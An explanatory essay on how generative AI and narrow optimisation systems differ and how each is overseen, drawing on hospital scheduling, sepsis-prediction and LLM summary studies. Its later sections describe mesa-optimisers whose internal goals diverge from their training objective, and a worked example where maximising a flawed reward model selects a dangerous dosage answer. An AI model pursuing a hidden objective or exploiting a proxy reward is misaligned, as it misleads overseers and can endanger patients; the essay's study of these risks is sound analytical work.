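# Open-ended generative AI and narrow optimisation systems: how they differ and how each can be overseen

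## Two kinds of AI system and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people associate with thinking. These systems differ a good deal in what they produce. An optimisation system chooses among, scores or ranks specified options to raise or lower a measurable quantity fixed in advance, called its objective. A generative system produces new content, such as text, images, code or designs, by sampling from a probability distribution learned from existing content. Many organisations now run both, sometimes on the same data, and have to decide what oversight each one needs. Oversight covers the testing, monitoring, human review and legal duties that keep a system's behaviour acceptable.

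Suppose a hospital runs three such systems. A scheduler assigns patients to appointments to minimise waiting. A second system scores each patient's risk of sepsis, the organ failure that can follow an infection. The third is an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a generative system for text. It drafts discharge summaries and answers any question a clinician types about a patient. The hospital is imaginary, but researchers have published tests of real systems similar to all three. The mixture is also realistic. TechTarget's *Survey* reported that 31.5% of US hospitals were already early adopters of generative AI within their record systems in 2024.

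### Three systems in one hospital

The nearest published match for the scheduler comes from two endoscopy units in Montreal. They gave nearly every patient a flat half-hour slot, although recorded procedures took anything from 2 to 85 minutes. Pham, Gachet and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing endoscopic procedure backlog by improving efficiency*, built a replacement and tried it in simulation. What goes in is a waiting list, with a due date for each patient (based on clinical priority) and an estimate of how long the procedure will take, plus the working hours of each doctor. What comes out is a doctor and a day for each patient, or no appointment in this period. The program searches for the schedule with the highest value of

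ω₁ × (patients scheduled) − ω₂ × (sum of the squared days overdue).

The weights ω₁ and ω₂ set how much each term counts relative to the other, and Pham and colleagues chose them so that headcount takes priority. Because delays are squared, one patient ten days late adds the same penalty as a hundred patients one day late, so the program tends to spread delay across patients. Constraints rule out some schedules, such as those that overfill a doctor's day or give one patient two appointments.

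Some of the scheduler's errors are easy to see, such as a double booking, which breaks a constraint, or a procedure that runs longer than estimated. Others cannot be detected from the objective. On a simulated list of 1,000 patients, the optimiser scheduled 826, compared with 780 using flat slots, and cut the average wait from 19.5 days to 17.3. It also scheduled fewer patients from the two most urgent groups (12 instead of 15, and 280 instead of 339) and more routine surveillance cases. Average delay fell in both urgent groups, so a hospital might accept the trade-off. But the objective is not enough to decide whether it should, because clinical priority enters the formula only through the due date.

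Even "waiting time" needs a clear definition before anyone minimises it. Pham and colleagues call the same average a waiting time in one place and a late time in another. *Intelligent Patient Appointment Schedules*, a review of the field, describes a scheduler for US veterans' clinics that balances the wait before the appointment date against the wait inside the clinic.

The real system behind the sepsis score is version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The model takes a patient's record as input and produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It is meant to give higher scores to patients who will develop sepsis, which can be checked against what later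 happens to them. The study measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis scored above a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model reached between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system. At a threshold low enough to catch 60% of cases, though, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

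So there is an answer key, but people still have to decide how to score the model against it. In another hospital's data, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports 0.86 for the same model when each hospital stay counts once and 0.62 when every prediction counts, with roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. The answer key also has gaps. Wong and colleagues counted a case only where clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a septic patient whom nobody treated counts as not having sepsis. Recorded sepsis is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what the hospital cares about.

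The assistant's output is harder to mark. Two good discharge summaries of the same hospital stay can differ in almost every sentence, so they can't be marked against a stored answer. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM tool at a Dutch academic hospital. The tool received basic patient details, the problem list, the clinical notes and a standard instruction, and wrote a short narrative of the stay. Clinicians then rated 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by the LLM, without knowing which was which. Median total scores were identical. The LLM's summaries were less complete and more concise, and both reviewers trusted them in 85.3% of cases, compared with 95.5% for the physicians' summaries. The raters noticed no invented facts, but they didn't have the full patient records,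 and a plausible invention is hard to spot from the summary alone.

Stanford's hospitals run an assistant called ChatEHR, which had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026, according to the Shah Lab. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) split 719 of ChatEHR's summaries into single claims and compared each claim with the source record. The average summary contained 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Unsupported statements are usually called hallucinations; fabrication is a plainer term for a false statement that a generative system presents as fact.

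Omissions are harder to find than false claims. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker can take the claims in a summary one by one, but has no fixed set of claims to check for what is missing. Someone has to read the whole chart and decide what belonged. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected physicians' comments on 147 AI summaries and counted 46 reports of missing information and 5 of fabricated or erroneous information. One of the five was a serious error, in which the summary described a heart-valve narrowing as moderate although the cardiologist had recorded it as severe.

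Users can also ask questions in their own words. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) found 46,485 distinct prompts among 80,465 tasks on Scout, a similar assistant at Duke University's hospitals. Nobody could have written a test for each prompt in advance. Catching a mistake can also require specialist knowledge. During testing of a discharge-summary task, the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error.

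### The machine-learning vocabulary

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means searching for parameter values that do well on an objective. Developers usually write that objective as a loss, a penalty to make as small as possible. *No AI Without PI!* (van der Aalst, 2025) gives the simplest version, which is to find the function f that minimises the error |f(x) − y| across the training data, a set of examples that each have known features x and a known result y.

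The Montreal scheduler contains a model of this sort, which estimates how long a procedure will last. Pham and colleagues had complete information on 1,253 patients. They trained the model on 1,002 of them and kept the other 251 as held-out test data, cases that play no part in training. This is necessary because a flexible model can nearly memorise its training cases and still do badly on new ones. On the held-out patients, the estimates were off by 5.67 minutes on average. The average procedure took 16.2 minutes, so the estimates are useful but not precise.

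This is supervised learning, in which every example has a label giving the right answer, here a duration in minutes. When the label is a category and the model outputs a probability, a common loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and about 2.30 if it was 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Lin and colleagues used this loss for their omission detector. Their labels recorded whether the content of each sentence in a patient's notes appeared in the summary that a clinician later wrote, and the model had to predict this for new patients.

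They took an existing language model for clinical text and continued training its last eight layers on the new task, a process called fine-tuning. The four health systems in the sepsis study did something similar when they adjusted Epic's model using data from their own past patients before switching it on.

Developers first train language models with self-supervised learning, in which the labels come from the data itself. The model predicts the hidden next word of a text, and the loss is computed by comparing its prediction with the actual word. No one has to annotate the text, so developers can train on enormous amounts of it. Van der Aalst illustrates the idea by counting phrases in the Harry Potter novels. If "turned on his" occurs 100 times and "heel" follows it 20 times, then "heel" gets a probability of 0.2 as the next word. Calculating this for every word that could follow gives a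 probability distribution, a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1.

Sampling means drawing one outcome at random according to those probabilities. A text generator samples a word, appends it, computes a new distribution and samples again, so the same opening can lead to different texts. Modern LLMs replace the counting with a large neural network, and they work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The limit on how much text a model can handle is also measured in tokens. The tool that Kahl and colleagues studied had a limit of 8,192 tokens for input and output combined, which in some cases was enough for only two notes. Developers can reduce the randomness. Mehri and colleagues' tool, for example, used a setting that makes the model choose the most probable token at each step.

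Reinforcement learning does not need labelled answers. The system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. Developers of chat assistants commonly add it after the self-supervised stage, with rewards based on human ratings or automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. None of these stages guarantees that an answer is true. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains that LLMs learn to produce plausible language and that, although later training often aims at accuracy and helpfulness, a fluent answer can still be wrong.

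### Predicting and prescribing

The sepsis model predicts, meaning that it estimates something about the world and people decide how to respond. The scheduler prescribes, which means it picks an action given a goal and some constraints. In practice, prediction and prescription are often combined. Montreal's scheduler predicts how long each patient will take, then prescribes a timetable based on those predictions. A sepsis score starts to direct what staff do once a hospital chooses the threshold that triggers an alert. That choice depends on the hospital, since the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory.

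The difference affects who is responsible for what, and when the optimising happens. Epic's developers optimised their model during training, so it only computes a score at the bedside, whereas a scheduler optimises every time it runs. Both are optimisation systems because their developers built each around one fixed measure, which is prediction error for the sepsis score and the weighted formula for the timetable. Anyone with the measure and the relevant data can calculate how well either system did by that measure.

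An open-ended output is one from a set too large to list, where many different answers can be acceptable. The second condition matters more for distinguishing generative systems from narrow optimisers, because an optimiser can also have too many possible outputs to list. With 1,000 patients and ten working days, the scheduler has 11¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to give each patient a day or no day, before anyone chooses a doctor or applies a constraint. It can handle this many options because its formula can compare any two timetables. No comparable formula exists for two discharge summaries, let alone for answers to two unrelated questions.

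An LLM also has a fixed objective during training, which is to minimise its loss on the next token. But a low loss shows that the model predicts text well, and the hospital installed the assistant to write summaries that a family doctor can act on. For the sepsis model, prediction error measures how well it does its job, though imperfectly. The gap between the training measure and the job is wider for the assistant, but this is a difference of degree. Van der Aalst, who sorts AI into generative, predictive and prescriptive types, warns that the boundaries are not crisp.

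### Whether the difference calls for different oversight

*The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025), a Brookings Institution analysis, argues that policy goes wrong when it treats AI as one thing, because systems for protein folding and text generation pose different risks and need different evaluation. Stanford's practice with ChatEHR partly fits that view. ChatEHR has an open chat window, but it also runs what Shah and colleagues call automations, which apply fixed instructions to fixed kinds of data, for example to screen patients for transfer to another unit. For each new automation, the team builds a set of cases with expert answers and reruns it whenever the underlying model changes. For the chat window, they found that no benchmark could anticipate what users would ask, so they rely on a training video, analysis of logged sessions, and ratings, which only about 5% of users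 leave.

Yet LLMs power both the automations and the chat window. Oversight at Stanford depended on whether someone had specified the task beforehand, which is not quite the same as which kind of system does the work. And the sepsis model needed a fresh check at every hospital even though it had a fixed measure. So the question is whether the difference between optimisation and generative systems itself calls for different oversight, and why, or whether it is mostly a proxy for other differences, such as how narrowly the task is defined and whether anyone can recognise a wrong answer.

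## Ways of classifying AI systems, and cases that are hard to place

People who contrast narrow optimisers with generative AI usually have a pair of examples in mind, something like a credit score and something like ChatGPT. Those two differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters for oversight. It is better to ask four questions about each system:

1. Is its objective fixed?
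2. Is its output closed or open?
3. Is its range of tasks narrow or wide?
4. How much does it do without a person?

### Four questions that can vary separately

A system has a fixed objective if its developers built it to do its job by raising or lowering a set measure. Having a training loss isn't enough, since LLMs have one too. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act, distinguish explicit objectives, such as a cost function developers write into the system, from implicit ones, which people can only infer from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. This distinction doesn't separate a sepsis score from a chat assistant, since both have an explicit objective.

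In its guidelines, the Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives, which it treats as internal to the system, from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. This distinction comes closer to separating open-ended systems from narrow ones. A company's document assistant might have the objective of answering questions accurately and the intended purpose of helping one department with its work. These can differ a lot, and the purpose may not be measurable as a number, whereas a chess engine's objective and purpose are nearly the same.

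Open output is the open-ended kind already described, such as a discharge summary. Output is closed if the developer specified the options with a list or a rule, or if something outside the system, such as a recording or the next day's weather, determines which answer was right.

A system can have a fixed objective and still produce open-ended output. For example, a company might train a text generator to write adverts that get as many clicks as possible. Clicks rank the adverts but don't determine which are acceptable, and a false advert might get many clicks. A system can also have a restricted set of outputs without being built to optimise for its task. If a bank asks a chatbot to answer yes or no to each loan application, there are only two possible answers, but nobody built the chatbot to optimise any measure of good lending.

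The range of tasks is the number of distinct tasks a system can do acceptably well, which is hard to count. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) compares several ways of measuring it for EU lawmakers. Regulators could count against an official list, but the candidate lists run from 213 tasks in BIG-bench, a set of tests for language models, to 19,500 in O\*NET, a US database of occupations. O\*NET counts "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks. A simple count also ignores quality. A crude autocomplete program could in theory write a whole report, but badly. Regulators could therefore require a minimum performance on each task, or look at how easily a system takes on a new task from an instruction or a few examples. They could also look for abilities that appear unplanned as models get larger, but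 these are hard to predict.

Companies have also struggled to classify their own systems. In a survey of EU start-ups that Uuk and colleagues cite, 45% thought their systems were general-purpose under an early draft of the legal definition, and another 13% weren't sure.

Of these tests, adaptability is probably the most useful for oversight, because a system's range can be wider than its owner intends. The developers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, had customised the language model GPT-3 for the game, but players could still type whatever they liked and found prompts that got it to do other things. Systems with the same kind of output can also differ in range. At Stanford, an automation that writes one kind of summary and a chat window that takes any question both produce open-ended text, but only the chat window has a wide range.

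How much a system does without a person depends on the organisation using it as well as on the developer. A hospital could show a sepsis score to a nurse, or it could let the score trigger an order for blood tests automatically. The system's objective, output and range would be the same in both cases. In the European Commission's example of recruitment software, suggesting a candidate is a recommendation if a person evaluates the suggestion, and a decision if the employer applies it automatically.

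### What the main taxonomies sort by

Researchers and regulators have mostly sorted systems by one or two of these questions, often assuming that they could infer the other answers from those.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) classifies AI systems mainly by the range of tasks they cover. It defines a task-specific system as one built to predict a particular outcome, almost always by supervised learning, and a general-purpose system as one trained by self-supervision, with no specific task in mind beyond the one that self-supervision requires. But it also gives "predictive" as a usual name for task-specific systems and "generative" for general-purpose ones, which mixes the type of output into a distinction about range. Its footnotes acknowledge exceptions, including self-supervised systems built for one task.

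Wang and colleagues accept this looseness because they are writing for policymakers. Task-specific systems mostly support decisions about people, in areas like hiring, credit and housing, and so raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency. A general-purpose model can do that work too, but it can also write children's stories or computer code, which raise different concerns. Wang and colleagues add that a general-purpose model stays general-purpose even after someone fine-tunes it to make predictions, partly because the company that built the original may know nothing about the later use. That seems right for tracing responsibility, but it is less helpful for deciding how to test the fine-tuned system, which now has a single task and makes predictions that may well be checkable against known answers.

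Van der Aalst classifies AI systems as generative, predictive or prescriptive, depending on whether their output is meant to be new content, a forecast or an action. The difference between two types can be small. A function that takes someone's gender, age and education and returns a likely income is predictive. It becomes prescriptive if it also takes the person's income and returns "credit" or "no credit", aiming for the largest number of customers who repay minus the number who don't. The objective has then changed from matching a recorded income to achieving a goal. Van der Aalst also describes generative AI as needing huge amounts of diverse, general data, which is true of chatbots but not of every generative system, as the weather example below shows.

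The European Commission lists four types of output (predictions, content, recommendations and decisions) and describes them as differing in their level of human involvement. The list doesn't quite work as a scale of autonomy, because the Commission's guidelines describe predictions as requiring the least human involvement and then describe decisions as involving no human intervention at all. Content is also hard to place. The Commission accepts that content can technically be understood as a sequence of predictions or decisions, but gives it a separate category because generative systems have made it so common.

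*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides systems into predictive and generative. Most predictive models are discriminative, meaning they learn only the boundary between categories, such as spam and legitimate email. Generative models produce content with properties similar to their training data. Attackers may want to put either kind out of action, make it give wrong outputs or extract private information from it. Attackers of generative systems may also aim for misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce.

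The risk of misuse seems to depend more on a system's open output and wide range of uses than on whether it is generative. A chatbot's owner needs restrictions because the chatbot can write almost anything for almost anyone. There is far less to restrict in a weather model, even if it is generative.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) comes closest to separating the questions. It gives each agent (a system that pursues goals by taking actions) a profile of four scores from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far the agent can act without outside direction, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. Goal complexity rises as the agent has to break a goal into more parts and balance them. Efficacy combines how much the agent can change its surroundings with what those surroundings are, so the same degree of control earns a higher score on a road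 than in a simulation.

A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, so one system can be more autonomous than another but less general. Scores can also change after release. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that new tools, memory or permissions can alter them considerably even when the underlying model is the same. However, they don't ask whether an agent's objective is fixed or its output is open-ended, which determines whether anyone can assess its work.

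### Eight hard cases

The table applies the four questions to systems that don't fit the popular contrast. Two of these systems use diffusion, which generates something by starting from random noise and removing it in steps.

| System | Fixed objective? | Output | Range of tasks | Work done without a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model using diffusion | Yes, to match measured structures | Mostly closed, since experiments can check it | Narrow | Predicts a structure; researchers decide how to use it |
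| Weather model using diffusion | Yes, to match recorded weather | Closed, since the weather settles it | Narrow | Produces forecasts; people act on them |
| Speech transcription | Yes, to match the words spoken | Closed, since the recording settles it | Narrow | Writes the transcript, which a person may or may not check |
| BERT, a language model that fills in missing words | Only once someone adapts it to a task | Closed: words or labels | Wide as a base, narrow once adapted | Little by itself |
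| Chess engine | Yes, to win | Closed: legal moves | Narrow | Chooses every move |
| Recommender | Usually, such as clicks | Closed: items in a catalogue | Narrow | Anything from a suggestion to a decision |
| Self-driving car | Partly; safety, speed and comfort compete | Closed for each command, open for a whole journey | Narrow | Nearly all the driving |
| Chatbot scoring loan applicants | No, unless the lender adds one | Closed if the lender accepts only a score | Wide model, narrow use | Depends on the lender |

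The protein and weather models show that a generative system need not be general-purpose. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes that proteins and other molecules take when they bind together. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that the model starts with random atom positions and repeatedly removes noise until it reaches a structure. Different starting noise can lead to a different structure, so the model has a distribution of answers rather than one. In most of their tests, they generated 25 structures per target and scored the one that the model's own confidence measure ranked highest.

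AlphaFold 3 can also invent plausible shapes for stretches of protein that have no settled shape, an error to which diffusion models are prone. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by adding training examples from an earlier model, in which these stretches usually appear as long, loose loops. AlphaFold 3 samples from a distribution and has its own form of hallucination, but researchers can check most of its output against laboratory measurements. One test of 428 structures counted a prediction as correct if it placed a small molecule within about 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its measured position.

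The weather model in *GenCast* (2023) works more like a text generator. It learns the probability distribution

p(Xᵗ⁺¹ | Xᵗ, Xᵗ⁻¹),

where X is the state of the world's weather and t counts time steps. In words, this is how likely each possible next state is, given the current state and the one before. As *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes, GenCast samples one step, feeds it back in as input and samples the next. The steps are 12 hours long, so a 15-day forecast takes 30 of them. An LLM writes a sentence in much the same way, one token at a time.

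Each run of GenCast gives one possible future, so forecasters want many runs to estimate how likely an event is. If a storm appears in 30 forecasts out of 50, they can estimate its chance at 60%. The developers trained GenCast on 40 years of weather records, and its forecasts were more accurate than those of the best system of its kind then in operation, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The training data were enormous but covered only weather, and the model only forecasts weather. The European Commission has used weather modelling as an example of a model that probably isn't general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

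Transcription is harder to classify because its output is text, like a chatbot's, but anyone with the recording can check a transcript against the words the speaker said. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* treats a model as general-purpose if its training used enough computing power and it can generate language or certain other kinds of content. That test alone would cover a large transcription model. The full guidelines make an exception for models limited to narrow tasks, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* mentions transcription as one example. The Commission used the type of output as a proxy for the range of tasks a model can do, so it needed an exception for models that generate such output but can do only narrow tasks.

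BERT is the opposite case, because developers can adapt it to many tasks, such as sorting messages by topic, but it has no real ability to generate text. It was trained to fill in words hidden in ordinary text. Wang and colleagues use BERT to show how difficult their own definition is to apply, since the model's training is self-supervised but it doesn't produce new, fluent text.

A chess engine is close to a pure optimiser, with one goal and a short list of legal moves. It also acts without anyone's approval, which shows that autonomy alone doesn't make a system worrying. A traditional chess program, which searches ahead using hand-written rules, falls outside the Commission's definition of AI altogether. A recommender is similar in form to a chess engine. But none of the four questions measures how much is at stake, so a system that recommends films and one that recommends job candidates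 can get identical answers, even though a mistake by the second may deprive someone of a job. Efficacy, in the profiles of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, comes closer to measuring the stakes, though that score also depends on how much control a system has.

Self-driving cars are the clearest example of a narrow system with high stakes. Waymo's car has the highest efficacy of the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile, but it can only drive. Its commands to the steering and brakes are simple, but its input is difficult to handle because, as the European Commission points out, a car can meet a practically infinite number of situations. Attackers can exploit this variety. Vassilev and colleagues cite well-known cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, or made vision systems read stop signs as speed-limit signs. Even a tester who knows the correct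 answer for every image in a test set would not know how the car will respond to an image outside that set.

The taxonomies disagree most about a chatbot that scores loan applicants. Wang and colleagues would class it as general-purpose, even if the lender fine-tuned it. Van der Aalst would call its work predictive if it returns a chance of repayment and prescriptive if it returns "credit" or "no credit". The Commission would call its output a recommendation if a loan officer reviews it and a decision if not. Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models can do predictive tasks, such as classifying text as positive or negative. Scoring a loan applicant would be another such task.

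These labels are all reasonable, and a bank that used only one would miss something. "General-purpose" is a warning that the developer may never have tested the model on loans. "Decision" is a warning that an applicant could be refused without anyone looking at the case. "Predictive" is a reminder that the bank can check the scores against who later repaid, which it couldn't do for an open chat window. That check leaves out people who were refused a loan, since they never get the chance to repay it.

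### Open-ended output and open-ended processes

"Open-ended" has a second meaning in AI research that is easy to confuse with open-ended output. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) use the term for a process that keeps producing artefacts that an observer finds both novel and learnable. These artefacts could be aircraft designs, proofs or game strategies.

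Their definition relies on an observer who watches the artefacts arrive and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artefact number T after seeing the first t. The process is novel if, however many artefacts the observer has seen, a less predictable one is always still to come:

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

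where E means the average over any randomness. It is learnable if seeing more artefacts always makes a given later one easier to predict:

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition. The observer can't predict individual dots, but soon learns how the dots vary overall, and after that there is nothing new to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new patterns of static, it fails the learnability condition, because earlier patterns don't help the observer predict the next one. The result also depends on who is observing. A mouse may find a series of aircraft designs novel but can't learn from them, while an engineering student can.

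Under this definition, a system can have closed output and still be open-ended. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, picks each move from the legal ones. But Hughes and colleagues treat the successive strategies it developed in training as its artefacts. These strategies kept surprising expert players, who learned from them to play better. Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo both open-ended and narrow. Their examples also include AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world. AdA stayed open-ended for only about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

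Hughes and colleagues use foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots, as their example of systems that are not open-ended, even though a chatbot can produce almost any kind of text. They argue that if developers train a model on a fixed dataset, an observer who can model that dataset will eventually stop being surprised by the output. They mention several limits to this argument. People can't remember everything in the dataset, so a model may go on seeming novel to them. Developers also retrain models on new data, and a model might combine ideas from its prompt in new ways if something outside it checks the results. Hughes and colleagues propose reinforcement learning as one way to make foundation models open-ended, so their argument applies best to a model that has only learned from a fixed collection of text.

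The two meanings lead to different problems for oversight. A doctor reviewing a discharge summary judges one piece of text and can check it against the patient's record. Someone overseeing an open-ended process has to keep up with a series of results that becomes less predictable by design. If the results become too complex for people to understand, they are no longer learnable for human observers, who can then no longer make informed decisions about how to guide the process.

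## Sampling from a distribution and maximising a score

Optimisers and generators perform different operations, and the difference is easiest to see in symbols. Let x stand for a possible output, such as a timetable or a paragraph. An optimiser has a function U that gives each x a score, and it returns the x with the highest score:

x* = argmax U(x).

A generator has a probability distribution over outputs and draws one of them at random:

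x ~ p(x | prompt),

where the bar means "given", since the probabilities depend on what the user typed.

The Montreal scheduler is an optimiser, so it should return the timetable with the highest score, however odd that timetable looks. A generator produces each output about as often as its distribution specifies, so most of its output is ordinary, and it will sometimes give a worse answer when a better one was available. The Dutch discharge-summary tool removed the randomness by always taking the most probable next token. This is a kind of maximisation, but it maximises p, and a probable sentence is typical but not necessarily true or useful.

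### Being optimised and being an optimiser

Developers optimise every model they train, including LLMs, whose parameters they find by minimising a loss. An LLM is therefore as much a product of optimisation as a sepsis score is. But the loss for predicting text is lowest when the model gives each possible continuation the right probability, rather than putting all the probability on the most likely one.

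Van der Aalst's phrase count shows why. In the Harry Potter example, "heel" follows "turned on his" 20% of the time. If a model gives "heel" a probability of q, and we lump all other words together, its average loss is

−0.2 ln q − 0.8 ln(1 − q).

This is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 1.86 at q = 0.9. The minimum is 0.50, at q = 0.2, which is the frequency in the books. The same holds for whole texts, because the average loss always equals

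(unpredictability of the data) + D(data ‖ model).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x) / Q(x)].

It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. So the best possible model reproduces the distribution of its training data, including the mistakes people make in it.

The training text also already exists, so a prediction can't change which word comes next. At this stage, no output can raise or lower the loss by affecting the world. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, point out that this objective prioritises statistical probability over factual correctness and safety, which is a large part of why developers add reinforcement learning afterwards.

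A system that has been optimised isn't necessarily an optimiser. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reserve "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. In their example, someone optimised a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. By this definition, the scheduler is an optimiser and the sepsis score isn't, although both are optimisation systems.

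A trained network could also run a search that nobody designed. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and they warn that its internal objective may differ from the one used in training. Suppose developers train an agent to reach doors in a maze, and every door happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things would earn the same reward. Developers could tell which one they had only when a maze had blue doors. Whether a network is an optimiser depends on how it works internally, so its behaviour in familiar tests can't show whether it is one.

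In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed that a model that has only learned to predict text can be thought of as a simulator. On this view, the network is something like a set of physical laws, and the characters in its text behave according to those laws. The model can write a villain with a plan without having a plan itself, and a different prompt would produce a character with the opposite goal. This matters for testing because a bad answer to one prompt may reveal more about that prompt than about everything the model can do.

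Critics accept parts of this but dislike the word "simulator". Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, prefers "predictor", because a model continuing a news story spreads its probability over all the writers and outlets that could have produced the text so far, rather than simulating one particular reporter. Greenblatt also shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee good generation. If an accurate model is altered so that, at every step, it gives a 1% chance to a token that never occurs in real text, its loss rises by only about 0.01 per token. But a 1,000-token passage it generates will almost certainly (99.996%) contain that token, and what the model does after that point barely affects its training loss. Only a perfect predictor is guaranteed to generate text that looks exactly like its data.

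Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. If a web page lists the product of two large primes followed by the primes, its author only had to multiply, but a predictor has to factorise. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. Commenters replied that this describes the training task and leaves open what kind of system the trained model is. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar objection to dismissing chatbots as mere next-token predictors.

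The simulator view fits best when a model has had no training after pretraining. A commenter on Greenblatt's post noted that the view predates ChatGPT. After fine-tuning, the commenter said, the number a model gives a word no longer estimates how often the word occurs in human text, but reflects something closer to how good the word is by the standards of the fine-tuning.

### Five answers and several ways to choose

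Developers usually want something between sampling and maximising. They start from the base distribution, the model's probabilities before any selection or reward training, and shift it towards outputs with high scores. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, so they are a proxy for quality.

Suppose an assistant can give only five answers to a patient's question about a painkiller. Four are safe and differ in how useful they are. The fifth is detailed and confident but recommends a dangerous dose. The reward model gives high scores to detail, so it ranks the dangerous answer first.

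| Answer | Base probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Good | 0.15 | 3 | 3 |
| Excellent | 0.049 | 4 | 4 |
| Dangerous | 0.001 | 8 | −20 |

Plain sampling gives an average true value of 0.5×1 + 0.3×2 + 0.15×3 + 0.049×4 − 0.001×20, or about 1.73. Maximising the proxy gives the dangerous answer every time, which has a true value of −20.

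**Best-of-n sampling** draws n answers from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest proxy score. It returns the dangerous answer whenever that answer is among the n, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The average true value rises to 2.62 with four draws and peaks at 3.16 with 18. It falls to 1.71 with 100 draws, slightly worse than with no selection, and to −11.18 with 1,000.

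Researchers often describe the strength of this selection by its divergence from the base distribution, using the formula ln n − (n−1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, not the exact value as earlier papers had claimed. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when each output is improbable and n isn't too large. For 18 draws in the painkiller example, it gives 1.95, and the true divergence is 1.80.

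**Reward training with a drift penalty** changes the model itself. Training seeks the distribution π with the highest value of

(average proxy score under π) − β × D(π ‖ p),

where β sets the price of moving away from the base distribution p. As Beirami and colleagues set out, the optimum is proportional to

p(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where r(x) is the proxy score. At β = 3, each extra point of score multiplies an answer's weight by about 1.4. The five weights are 0.698, 0.584, 0.408, 0.186 and 0.014, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 36.9%, 30.9%, 21.6%, 9.8% and 0.8%. The average true value is 1.88, a small improvement on sampling.

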